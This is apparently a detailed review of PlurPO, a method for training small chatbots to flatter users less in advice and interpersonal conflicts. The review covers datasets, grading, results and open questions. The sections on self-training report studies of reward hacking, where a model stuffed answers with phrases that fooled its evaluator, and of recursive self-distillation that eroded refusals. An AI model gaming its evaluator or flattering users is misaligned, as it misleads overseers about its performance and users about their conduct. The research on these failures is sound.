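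Their results by round don't show this harm yet, since 45.0% is within the margin of error of the human rate on the same questions, 49.6%. The harm appears in the trial with α at 0.8, where nothing in the votes stopped the model from falling below the human rate. After the same three rounds, that model endorsed users 33% of the time, far below the human 53%.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw the same thing in clinical counselling, which is closer to personal advice than mathematics is. As they trained a model against a reward model, its score kept rising but its results on outside tests eventually declined, so they could not have used the score alone to decide when to stop.

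### The human data behind the stopping point

PlurPO's training pairs contain no human labels. The simulated stakeholders may determine the direction of the model's change, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used human data to decide how far it went. They tuned the prompts, α and the number of rounds so that the model's endorsement rate would match that of people's replies to advice questions. Across the values they tried, changing α alone could move the final rate from 80% to 33%, and stopping a round early would have left it at 70%.

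The choice of α depended partly on the human rate. An α of 0.7 brought the model slightly closer to that rate than 0.5 did (3.3 points away instead of 4.6), but 10% of its replies showed role confusion. An α of 0.25 led to less role confusion than either, so without the human rate there would have been no reason to prefer 0.5.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the 2,000 tuning questions and tested on new ones, so the result isn't merely a product of tuning. They also used the same settings, without further tuning, for harmful statements and for two collections of Reddit conflicts. Knowing the target was not enough by itself, because when they gave an automatic prompt-writing tool the human rate as its goal, it found no instruction that brought the untrained model closer to that rate. Still, "no ground-truth labels" describes only the training data and not the whole process of building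 the model.

The target also depends on how one measures it. In an earlier study, Cheng and colleagues found a human endorsement rate of 39% on general advice questions, while the human rate on the tuning questions was 52.7% with a reworded grading prompt. The model's rate would change with the grading too, so the human and model replies need the same grader. A developer who used the newer grader but aimed for 39% would train for too long.

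### Training repeatedly on a model's own judgments

Several studies from 2026 examine what happens when a model keeps learning from its own verdicts. They support PlurPO's decision to freeze the supervisor, but also show that freezing it does not remove the risk.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models answer safety questions, judge their own answers and train on those verdicts for three rounds. They used GPT-5's verdicts as the standard of correct judgment. Three models maintained their answer quality, but the share of good answers from the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. The researchers then flipped some of another model's verdicts to control how often it agreed with GPT-5 at the start. At 72% agreement, answer quality fell by 12.8 points after the first update if the judge was updated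 with the model, and by 0.1 points if the judge was kept frozen.

A model trained with a frozen judge still learns the judge's original mistakes. At 17% agreement, the first update alone caused a drop of about 30 points, and freezing the judge could only limit the further drop to 6 points instead of 49. In the same experiment, self-training stopped helping between 81% and 72% agreement. That range depends on the model and the task, and nobody has measured how often PlurPO's supervisor agrees with real stakeholders, so it's unclear whether they agree often enough for self-training to help.

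*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a related danger when developers retrain the reward model on the chatbot's latest outputs. The chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and the retraining then reinforces the error. PlurPO never retrains its supervisor, so this loop can't start, but the trained model can still learn to produce more of whatever the supervisor overrates.

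Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, rewarding it when an evaluator answered yes to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without an answer key. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A panel of four evaluators from different model families, three of them frozen, didn't prevent the collapse. PlurPO's four judges are all the same model, so they offer less protection than that panel. PlurPO's main protection is that it stops after three rounds.

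### Progressive misalignment

The other danger is a side effect that wouldn't show up in the votes. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a procedure in which a model answers a prompt with an extra cue, then trains to respond the same way without it. The updated model repeats the process. They used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely, and harmless cues such as "Excellent".

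Although the first answers were all safe, Qwen3 14B gradually stopped refusing. Its compliance rate on a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to 97%. Compliance still reached 64% when the feedback came instead from a simulated user instructed to accept refusals. The authors tentatively suggest that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repetition amplifies the change. The effect grew with model size, and very long training eventually produced gibberish.

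PlurPO's special drafting instructions resemble the cue because they are present while the model drafts but not while it trains. Among the harmful versions of the experiment, the one that trained on text written with the cue, as PlurPO does with its instructions, generally did more damage.

But PlurPO differs in important ways. It discards or penalises drafts that a simulated judge vetoes, keeps a frozen reference model in its loss, and drafts afresh only three times. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reported each model at the stage where it complied most without producing gibberish, so their figures are close to a worst case. Harmless prompts caused the problem when they were selected for that purpose, but not when they were chosen at random. Ordinary quarrels are therefore probably safer training material than the statements of harmful intent, which are PlurPO's closest equivalent to the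 20 harmful requests.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' published checks would not settle the matter. They found that Qwen3-8B followed instructions as well after training as before, but the misaligned models in the other study also kept their ability to follow instructions. The test on harmful statements measures whether the model approves of a plan, not whether it would help carry it out, and a model could criticise someone for wanting to forge a signature and then explain how to do it.

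### Stopping without a human target

A developer working on disputes between tenants and landlords, for example, may have thousands of user prompts but no human replies. The easiest option is then to reuse the published α and number of rounds, which at least worked on several kinds of prompt for the same model. The share of drafts that the judges accept is a poor guide to when to stop, because it rose throughout the three rounds and would keep rising even in an over-optimised model.

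The most direct solution is to collect human replies, but 100 would be too few. Only about 40% of human replies to the advice questions took an explicit side, so 100 replies would leave around 40 to count. The margin of error would then be 15 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish the second round from a human rate of 55%. With 1,000 replies, the margin would be about five points.

A developer could also test the model without human verdicts by giving it both people's accounts of each dispute separately, as in *ELEPHANT*. Blaming both narrators is a sign that the model is too critical, and clearing both is a sign of flattery. Training could stop when the two happen about equally often. This rule assumes that disputes where nobody is at fault are about as common as those where both people are, which will not always be true. But it would catch a model that has gone from flattering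 narrators to criticising them too much.

Another option is to test the model on clear-cut cases. Few people would blame a user for refusing to lend a car to a drunk friend, or defend one who read a flatmate's diary aloud at a party. A hundred stories of each kind would show whether the model still criticises people who deserve it and when it starts criticising people who don't. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems prevented most of the late collapse. Unlike arithmetic problems, most quarrels have no true answer, so the model's performance on clear cases may be a poor guide to its performance on difficult ones.

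Whichever check a developer chooses, they should keep part of the test material out of the tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports an automatic judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used to adjust it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. After each round, the developer should also rerun a benchmark of harmful requests and count the replies written in a stakeholder's voice. If either result gets markedly worse, the developer should go back to the previous round's model.

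## Testing the trained model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PlurPO on four datasets, each with its own definition of a good answer. For each dataset they trained a separate model on 1,000 prompts and tested it on another 1,000.

| Dataset | What the user writes | Target | Sign of flattery | Sign of over-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEQ (open-ended questions) | A request for advice | Endorse users as often as people do | A rate above the human one | A rate below it |
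| PAS (problematic action statements) | A sentence stating harmful intent | Never endorse | Any explicit endorsement | None |
| AITA | A post from r/AmITheAsshole | Match the top-rated reply's verdict | Clearing a user whom that reply blamed | Blaming a user whom it cleared |
| AITA-Flipped | One conflict, told by each side in turn | Blame one narrator and clear the other | Clearing both | Blaming both |

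The advice questions come from earlier studies that compared human and AI advice. Each question has one human reply, from Reddit or a professional columnist. The published collection has 3,027 questions, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe using 2,000 for tuning and a different 2,000 for training and testing. They don't explain where the extra questions came from, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the released data for overlap.

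To build PAS, Cheng and colleagues took sentences from the forum r/Advice that described something the writer had done or planned to do. They then used GPT-4o to select those in categories such as deception or self-harm. Two research assistants checked 388 of the sentences. One thought that 85% described actions it would be harmful to affirm, and the other thought 97% did. A sensible adviser might therefore support 3 to 15% of these actions, so a target of zero endorsements is slightly too strict.

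### The judge model

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini graded the replies. For OEQ and PAS, it gave each reply one of four labels: explicit endorsement, implicit endorsement, neutral or critical. A reply that builds its advice on the user's plan without questioning it counts as an implicit endorsement. A reply that only comforts the user counts as neutral, and criticism of other people in the story doesn't count as criticism of the user. For the two Reddit datasets, GPT-5-mini recorded whether the reply blamed the user, cleared them or did neither. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had added guidelines to an earlier grading prompt to correct mistakes they noticed, but PlurPO did best with both the revised prompt and the original.

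Before grading, GPT-5-mini filtered out replies that didn't engage with the user's situation, such as comments on the user's grammar. If a model produced no usable reply in five attempts, the researchers dropped the prompt. This matters most for perspective shift, because the published margins of error imply that it produced usable replies to only about 700 of the 1,000 harmful statements. Its scores exclude the failed replies, which real users would see.

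### Main results

These are averages over four small models: Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

| | Untrained | After PlurPO |
|---|---|---|
| OEQ: distance from the human endorsement rate | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| PAS: endorsement rate | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| AITA: users cleared although the top-rated reply blamed them | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| AITA-Flipped: both narrators cleared | 62.9% | 26.6% |

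For Qwen3-8B alone, the endorsement rate on advice questions fell from 82.6% to 48.6%, compared with 49.6% for the human replies. (Another table in the paper gives 48.9% instead of 48.6%, a difference of one response.) On harmful statements, the rate fell from 52.3% to 2.8%.

Most of the average improvement on advice questions comes from Qwen3-8B, which went from 33 points away from the human rate to 1. If the average gives the four models equal weight, the other three went from an average of about 13 points away to about 10. By the same calculation, their average on harmful statements fell from about 28% to 4%. The evidence that PlurPO stops small models from approving of harmful plans is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it brings their everyday advice into line with people's.

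Even for Qwen3-8B, which closely matches the human rate, the true difference could be about 8 points in either direction, given the published margins of error. Those margins account only for chance variation in which responses the judge counted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different random seeds, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

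A model can also match the human rate while endorsing the wrong people. If half of a group of users deserve support, a model that endorses only the other half still has the right rate. The Reddit datasets help detect this error because each AITA post has a verdict.

### What the endorsement rate leaves out

The endorsement rate on advice questions covers only the replies that took an explicit side, which were 115 of 1,000 before training and 282 afterwards. The four labels add up to 100%, so subtracting the trained model's published rates for explicit replies (28.2%) and neutral replies (5.6%) leaves 66.2% that were implicit endorsements.

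| Per 1,000 replies to advice questions | Untrained Qwen3-8B | After PlurPO | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit endorsement | 95 | 137 | 190 |
| Explicit criticism | 20 | 145 | 193 |
| Neutral | 39 | 56 | 95 |
| Implicit endorsement | 846 | 662 | 522 |

As in the results by round, the rate fell because criticism became more common, not because endorsements became rarer. The trained model still criticised users less often than people did, so the counts are not evidence of over-criticism on these questions.

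The improvement looks smaller if implicit endorsements count too. By this measure, the untrained model endorsed 94% of users, the trained model 80% and people 71%, so PlurPO closed about three-fifths of the gap instead of nearly all. The estimate is rough because an earlier judge could not reliably distinguish implicit endorsement from neutrality when Cheng and colleagues compared it with human graders. But even if the two labels are combined, the trained model avoided taking an explicit side in 72% of its replies, compared with 62% for people.

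The explicit endorsement rate understates the improvement on harmful statements. The untrained model explicitly endorsed about 80 of the statements and criticised 73, while roughly half of its replies were implicit endorsements. After training, it explicitly endorsed 24 and criticised 831, and implicit endorsements fell to 4.5% of replies. Explicit and implicit endorsements together fell from about 60% of replies to 7%.

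Nearly all the statements in PAS describe something harmful, so a model that criticised every user would get a perfect score. The test can't show whether the PAS model would also criticise someone who wrote "I'm handing in my notice tomorrow". A fair test would mix in harmless plans written in the same style.

### Simpler remedies

A developer would want to know whether a line in the prompt can have the same effect as training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried five prompting methods on Qwen3-8B. One added "Be critical." to the user's message, another told the model not to be sycophantic, and a third asked for honesty. The fourth told the model to look for misconceptions in the question before answering, and the fifth was perspective shift.

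PlurPO came closest to the human rate on advice questions. On harmful statements, its endorsement rate was either the lowest or statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. It differed more clearly in how often it took a side on those statements, which it did in 86% of replies, compared with 51% for the "Be critical." prompt and 17 to 31% for the other prompts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that saying nothing about a harmful plan can come across as approval.

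The paper describes the prompt "Be critical." as surprisingly effective. On advice questions, the model given this prompt took a side in 25% of replies, compared with 28% for PlurPO. The prompt requires no training, so it is a sensible first thing to try, though prompting methods often produced replies that failed the filter.

Another possible remedy is to train the model not to take sides. For this comparison, called DPO-Neutral, the researchers generated half of the drafts with the plain prompt and half with an instruction to be neutral. They then trained the model to prefer any draft that GPT-5-mini labelled neutral. After three rounds, 45% of the model's replies to advice questions and 96% of its replies to harmful statements were neutral.

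When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, DPO-Neutral replied "Your feelings are valid" and didn't discuss the cheating. PlurPO's model called it "a betrayal of trust". Across the harmful statements, DPO-Neutral comforted users and accepted their version of events significantly more often than PlurPO's model did. In the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues had also found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

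This is a weaker case against neutrality than it seems. The grading prompt labels a reply neutral if it addresses only the user's feelings, so DPO-Neutral was trained to prefer comforting replies as well as balanced ones. A model trained to set out both sides of a quarrel might do better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test one.

### Do the simulated stakeholders matter?

Two comparisons already mentioned leave out parts of PlurPO. In one, the untrained model is only told to consider the stakeholders, and in the other, the model is trained on its own choices between two drafts.

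| Qwen3-8B on advice questions | Endorsement rate | Explicit endorsements | Explicit criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.6% | 95 | 20 |
| Told to consider stakeholders | 68.1% | 62 | 29 |
| Trained on its own preferences | 88.9% | 152 | 19 |
| PlurPO | 48.6% | 137 | 145 |

Both trained models explicitly endorsed users more often than the untrained model did, but only the one trained with PlurPO also became more critical. Training on the model's own preferences raised the endorsement rate on harmful statements from 52.3% to 59.2%.

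PlurPO differs from training on the model's own preferences in two ways. It adds other people's points of view, and it replaces a choice between two drafts with a decision to accept or veto each one. The model might have become more critical if a single simulated user, or an impartial judge, had accepted or vetoed the drafts. Using several points of view is the main idea behind PlurPO, and testing those versions would show whether it is necessary.

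### Why human labels helped so little

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared PlurPO with four methods that had access to human replies or to the human endorsement rate. None brought the model closer to people's behaviour on advice questions. It would be surprising if a model learned more from people it had made up than from real ones, but each method had a weakness that could explain its failure.

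In the most direct method, Qwen3-8B wrote ten plain drafts for each question, and those that matched the human reply's label ranked above the rest. The final endorsement rate was 89%.

The shortage of critical drafts probably explains this. People endorsed and criticised users about equally often, but only 9.5% of the untrained model's replies were explicit endorsements and 2% were criticisms. So when the human reply was critical, there was usually no critical draft to reward.

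As a rough calculation, if each of ten drafts has probability q of matching the human label, the expected number of pairs is 90 × q × (1 − q). That gives 7.7 pairs when the person endorsed the user and 1.8 when the person criticised them. About 81% of the pairs that reward an explicit stance would therefore reward endorsement, almost exactly the untrained model's rate. This assumes that the model's stance is unrelated to the person's, but the shortage of pairs that reward criticism would remain without that assumption.

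On harmful statements, the same method always labelled criticism as the right answer, and the endorsement rate fell to 8.4%. So human labels might work much better with PlurPO's more varied drafts, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report trying that combination.

Two of the other methods used GEPA, a tool that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps a new version only if it scores better. One of these methods gave a reply a point if its label matched the human reply's. This scoring favours the untrained model, which almost always endorses implicitly, because more than half of the human replies were implicit endorsements. If a model's labels were otherwise unrelated to the human ones, the untrained model would match about 47% of the time, while a model with exactly the human mix of labels would match only 35%. GEPA would therefore have rejected an instruction that produced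 the human mix, unless it also helped the model predict which users people would criticise.

The version of the prompt search that aimed for the human endorsement rate (51.3% on the questions used to set that target) stopped after only ten proposals. Asking the model to consider stakeholders lowered its endorsement rate to 68.1%, so there was at least one better instruction than the search found. The search failed more because it was short than because of a limit on what prompts can do.

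The last method placed five questions with their human replies before each new question, as if they were earlier turns in the conversation. The endorsement rate hardly changed, at 84.0%. Five examples may be too few to show how often people disagree, since on average only one would contain explicit criticism.

### Blaming people who did nothing wrong

On AITA, the Qwen3-8B model trained with PlurPO cleared fewer users who were at fault than any alternative did, but it blamed more users who weren't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still consider it the best model overall because it had a significantly higher macro-F1 score. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "at fault" and "not at fault", so both verdicts count equally.

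The score can hide an increase in the share of innocent users who are blamed, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 500 guilty users and 500 innocent ones. The untrained model clears 75% of the guilty users and blames 5% of the innocent ones. The trained model clears 34% of the guilty users and blames 30% of the innocent ones.

| | Wrongly cleared | Wrongly blamed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
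| Untrained | 375 | 25 | 0.54 |
| Trained | 170 | 150 | 0.68 |

The macro-F1 score improves, even though the model tells six times as many innocent people that they were at fault. Whether that is progress depends on which mistake does more harm. Someone wrongly cleared may not apologise for something they should regret, while someone wrongly blamed may apologise to a person who mistreated them. A developer would have to decide how to weigh these harms, because the score doesn't settle that.

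On AITA-Flipped, the model blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both, so its mistakes weren't biased towards criticism. But tossing a coin would give the same result, clearing both narrators 25% of the time and blaming both 25% of the time. The four PlurPO models cleared both 26.6% of the time on average. If they blamed both as often as they cleared both, they gave opposite verdicts in at most 47% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin. The untrained models gave opposite verdicts in at most 37%.

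Random verdicts could score well, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked for them. They ran the trained Qwen3-8B models ten times on each of 250 prompts per dataset and calculated how often two replies to the same prompt took the same side.

| | Same prompt | Different prompts | Coin toss, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEQ | 89% | 51% | 68% |
| PAS | 97% | 92% | 57% |
| AITA | 76% | 57% | 55% |
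| AITA-Flipped | 78% | 51% | 55% |

The coin scores above 50% because one side usually leads by chance in a small number of tosses. The effect is largest on OEQ, probably because most replies there took no explicit side, which left only a few per prompt to compare.

The verdicts clearly depend on the story, so they weren't purely random. But someone who asked for a verdict on the same quarrel twice would get opposite answers about a quarter of the time. There are no figures for the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training made its verdicts more stable or less. The result for PAS is weak evidence of stability, because a model that criticises nearly everyone will always seem consistent.

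A model can do well on the AITA-Flipped test with consistently wrong verdicts, because the test counts any pair of opposite verdicts as a success, even if the model blames the person who was wronged and clears the other person. The top-rated Reddit reply cleared the original poster in every pair, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could have reported how often the model cleared the right person.

### Are strangers' verdicts the right target?

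All these results use human judgments as the standard, and researchers disagree about whose judgments to use. Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science* by a biologist at Peking University, questions the original comparison between chatbots and people. According to the excerpts in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they flatter each other too. A stranger on Reddit can call someone selfish without having to deal with them afterwards.

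In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play, because a friend, an editor and a neutral adviser should not all agree with someone equally often. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online workers as the comparison. But they accept that any single human standard is imperfect, and that nobody yet knows whether friends' responses would be closer to the chatbots'.

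This reply fits the *Science* study better than it fits PlurPO. PlurPO trains a model to satisfy simulated stakeholders, then tests it against the verdicts of people with no stake. Stakeholders and outsiders can disagree, so matching Reddit more closely doesn't show that the real stakeholders would find the advice acceptable.

Ordinary readers also disagree with top Reddit comments quite often. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people posts for which both the top Reddit comment and the reply under study blamed the poster. When that reply came from an AI, in 27% of cases participants thought the poster was not in the wrong.

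That result affects how to read PlurPO's AITA score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count an error whenever the model clears a user whom the top-rated reply blamed, so their target is 0%. If the aim were instead to clear these users as often as ordinary readers do, the target would be nearer 27%, and PlurPO's average of 34.1% would already be close. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different selections of posts and Isley and colleagues left out sensitive topics. But lowering the rate much further could make the model harsher than most people.

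### Flattery and tact

Isley and colleagues' main criticism is that tests of social sycophancy can misclassify tact as flattery. They studied conversational receptiveness, which means disagreeing with someone while showing that you understand their view. "I can see why you were hurt, but reading her messages was wrong" is more receptive than "You were wrong", although the user is at fault in both.

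GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote human comments to be more receptive, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments still scored as more sycophantic on a combination of four common measures: emotional validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and positivity. Participants rated the rewritten comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who believed the poster was in the wrong also preferred them. When the original reply came from an AI, the improvement was only 0.13 points, partly because those replies were already more receptive.

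This criticism mostly doesn't apply to PlurPO's main results, which use the endorsement rate. That rate isn't one of the four measures, and its grading prompt distinguishes comfort from approval of an action. The criticism applies more directly to the comparison with DPO-Neutral, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the validation and framing measures to show that neutrality fails. In the main paper, they limit that comparison to harmful statements, where sympathy is harder to defend.

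None of PlurPO's tests measure tact. They count a reply as criticism whether it calls the user selfish or gently explains the other person's side. If the model learned to be blunt, users might stop listening, and its advice would not help the people it was meant to protect.

Isley and colleagues also propose a test of flattery that needs no human verdicts. The model judges each story twice, once told as the user's own and once as a stranger's. The score is the share of stories in which the model blames the stranger more, plus half the share in which it blames both equally. If it blames the stranger more in 20 of 100 stories, the user more in 10, and both equally in 70, the score is 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55. A score of 0.5 means that the user gets no special treatment.

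GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. By this measure, leading models no longer favour users in Reddit conflicts just because the user is the one telling the story. But the version about a stranger contains only the user's side, so a model could pass this test and still find both narrators not at fault on AITA-Flipped.

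The test would check whether PlurPO over-corrects. A score well below 0.5 would mean that training had made the model harder on its users than on strangers, regardless of Reddit users' verdict on them.

The same study suggests a way to combine firmness with tact. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it began to favour the user. When Claude wrote its answer and then rewrote it to be more receptive without changing the verdict, the score rose only to 0.48. A developer could add a similar rewriting step after a PlurPO model gives its advice.

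### What experts count as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 researchers. Of the researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Agreement between individual experts was only 0.18, where 1 means identical ratings. The average over all 106 experts was much more stable.

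Those averages support some of PlurPO's tests more than others. On a scale from −3 to +3, the experts gave 1.34 to a model that changes its view of a personal conflict to match the user's, which is very similar to what AITA-Flipped tests for. They gave 0.21, close to neutral, to deference shown only through tone or a lack of criticism. So the experts would probably agree that clearing both narrators is sycophantic, but they might not say the same of many of the implicit endorsements on OEQ.

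A good result on one test is also weak evidence of how a model will do on others. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark for giving in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. PlurPO's four datasets all concern personal conduct, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not claim that a PlurPO model would resist a user who insists on a wrong date or a false medical belief.

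### What nobody has tested

No published experiment has had users talk to a PlurPO model. Its developers chose to measure the endorsement rate because the *Science* study had linked flattering replies to people's willingness to apologise. But that study compared replies written to approve with replies written to disapprove, so it doesn't show that lowering a model's endorsement rate from 83% to 49% would make its users more likely to repair a friendship.

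*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers a better design. It reports user studies that compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and, in two of the studies, with one that challenges the user. All versions had the same instructions on tone and style, so differences in the results should come from the AI's stance. Adding a PlurPO model and the same model before PlurPO training would show whether the training helps people and whether they would keep using the model afterwards.

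Participants could also rate the replies with *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that its developers validated in four studies. It separates excitement, a facet of sycophancy that people tend to view positively, from obsequiousness, which they do not. The ratings could show whether PlurPO removes the fawning or just the warmth.

Real stakeholders haven't judged the advice either. A researcher could recruit pairs of flatmates or siblings who had recently quarrelled, have one describe the quarrel to the model, and ask both whether they could accept the reply. Stray and colleagues' survey, which asked people on opposing political sides to rate the same responses, shows that such a comparison can work on a large scale. The study could also test the simulated votes by having the supervisor predict each person's verdict beforehand.

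All four datasets consist of single messages, but people who dislike advice often argue back. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that its model Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Those conversations may also have differed in other ways, but PlurPO doesn't directly train a model to hold its position. A model that tells a user to apologise might withdraw the advice as soon as the user replies, "You don't know what she's like."

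It is also unclear whether one model can do well on all four datasets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested each PlurPO model on the same kind of prompt it was trained on, and they report no results for a model trained on one dataset and tested on another. A public chatbot gets every kind of message and can't switch models whenever a request for advice turns into a statement of harmful intent. The simplest missing experiment is to train one model on a mixture of all four datasets and test it on each. This would show whether learning to condemn harmful plans makes the model harsher towards people who only want advice.

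## Running the method on a different model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tuned PlurPO's prompts and settings for Qwen3-8B. When they ran the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, the stakeholders that Llama simulated vetoed every response it wrote, which left no preference pairs to train on. The researchers attribute the failure to differences in the models' abilities and behaviour, which matter a great deal here because each model produces its own training data.

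A panel can come close to this even if no judge is extreme. If four judges each independently veto 70% of drafts, fewer than 1% of drafts pass, and 92% of prompts have no passing draft among their ten.

Despite this failure, Llama may judge well on other tasks. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small models could decide whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct, given a reference answer. When giving quick one-word verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B was right 86.8% of the time and Qwen3-8B 89.0%. Phi-4 came first on this task but only ninth at rating conversations. A general ranking of judges is therefore a poor guide to choosing a supervisor, and a developer has to look at each candidate's votes.

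### Checks before training

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, port the method. They instructed it to generate draft replies to a handful of advice questions, collect the votes, and compare them with its own view of which replies should pass. It could spend at most $3 on calls to outside models and could not start a training run. It had to use the same settings for all four datasets and record what it tried and saw.

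A developer can do the same by hand. Twenty prompts produce 200 drafts and 800 votes, enough for five checks:

1. Count the prompts with at least one passing and one failing draft, since only these produce pairs. If none of the 20 qualifies, the true share is probably below 14%, and most of the computation would be wasted.
2. Count each judge's vetoes separately. A low pass rate can come from four fairly strict judges or from one who rejects everything, and these need different remedies.
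3. Compare the veto rates for drafts that endorse the user and drafts that push back, which were nearly equal for Qwen3-8B. A large gap would push the model in the same direction on almost every prompt.
4. Read the drafts for repeated phrases, comments on the user's grammar, and replies written as a character in the story.
5. Check the stance labels, since every vote depends on them.

Using Claude Code for this slightly weakens the claim that PlurPO needs no stronger model. Claude labelled no training pairs, but its assessment of the votes influenced the settings used to produce them.

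### Four adjustments, in order

The instructions ask for as few changes as possible and list four to try, roughly in this order.

| Adjustment | Problem it addresses | What "acceptable to all" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Run fewer rounds | The trained model is too critical | The same test, but the model moves less far towards passing it |
| Replace the two perspective-shift drafts with plain ones | The model is too critical, or these drafts turn into repetitive text | The same judges, with a narrower choice of replies |
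| Drop the user's vote | The simulated user vetoes nearly all criticism | Acceptable to everyone except the person asking |
| Add guidelines to the voting prompt | The judges keep making one specific mistake | Acceptable to people whose objections the developer considers valid |

The first two adjustments could not have made the method work on Llama. Its panel had already vetoed everything, including the plain drafts, so there was no first round of training to shorten. Dropping the user's vote helps only if the other three judges accept something. If each judge vetoes 70% of drafts, dropping the vote raises the share of prompts with a passing draft only from 8% to 24%, and the rest go unused. It also removes the main protection against harsh replies, so a developer who does this should check the tone of the accepted drafts.

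Trying fewer rounds may help because drafts written in a stakeholder's voice can accumulate in later rounds, and this made at least one model too critical. An untrained model's drafts don't show how many rounds to use, so it is safer to save the model after every round and choose the number after seeing the test results.

Guidelines come last because they have had only small effects. They also change the method most subtly. Telling judges to ignore a certain kind of complaint replaces part of the simulated person's opinion with the developer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't list the final settings for each model, so the scripts released with the paper are the place to look for what fixed Llama.

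### Results for Phi-4, Llama and Granite

After these adjustments, PlurPO reduced flattery in all three model families on three of the four datasets. On harmful statements, the trained versions of Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite-4.1-8B endorsed users less often than the untrained models or those trained with any competing method. They also cleared both narrators of blame least often on AITA-Flipped, and on AITA they cleared significantly fewer users who were at fault.

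After training, Phi-4 and Llama were within the margin of error of the human endorsement rate on ordinary advice questions. Granite matched that rate before training but not after, probably because training made it too critical. The three models' small average improvement on these questions includes Granite's decline, so the average improvement for Phi-4 and Llama alone must be larger.

The Granite results show why the untrained model should be measured first. If it already endorses users about as often as people do, training it on advice questions can only make that result worse, though the model may still be too willing to approve of harmful plans.

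Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked whether training damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. The scores are averages out of 100.

| | Untrained | Trained on OEQ | Trained on PAS | Trained on AITA | Trained on AITA-Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.5 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
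| Phi-4 | 69.7 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 87.0 | 87.2 |

Only two of the 16 trained models differ significantly from their starting point on IFEval. Phi-4 lost about four points after training on advice questions (p = 0.007) and about five after training on harmful statements (p = 0.002). Only the second loss would meet a strict correction for 16 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.003. The loss is small, but a developer porting the method should run IFEval, along with tests of knowledge and reasoning, which it doesn't cover.

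### Why a stronger supervisor did not help

If a model's own panel votes badly, a more capable model could do the voting instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B. They still trained Qwen3-8B and had it write the drafts, but a more capable model named the stakeholders, labelled the drafts and voted. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 gave nearly the same results as the default on advice questions, harmful statements and AITA. Results with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and with Claude Opus 4.8 were statistically indistinguishable from the default. DeepSeek-V4 consistently produced the worst-performing model.

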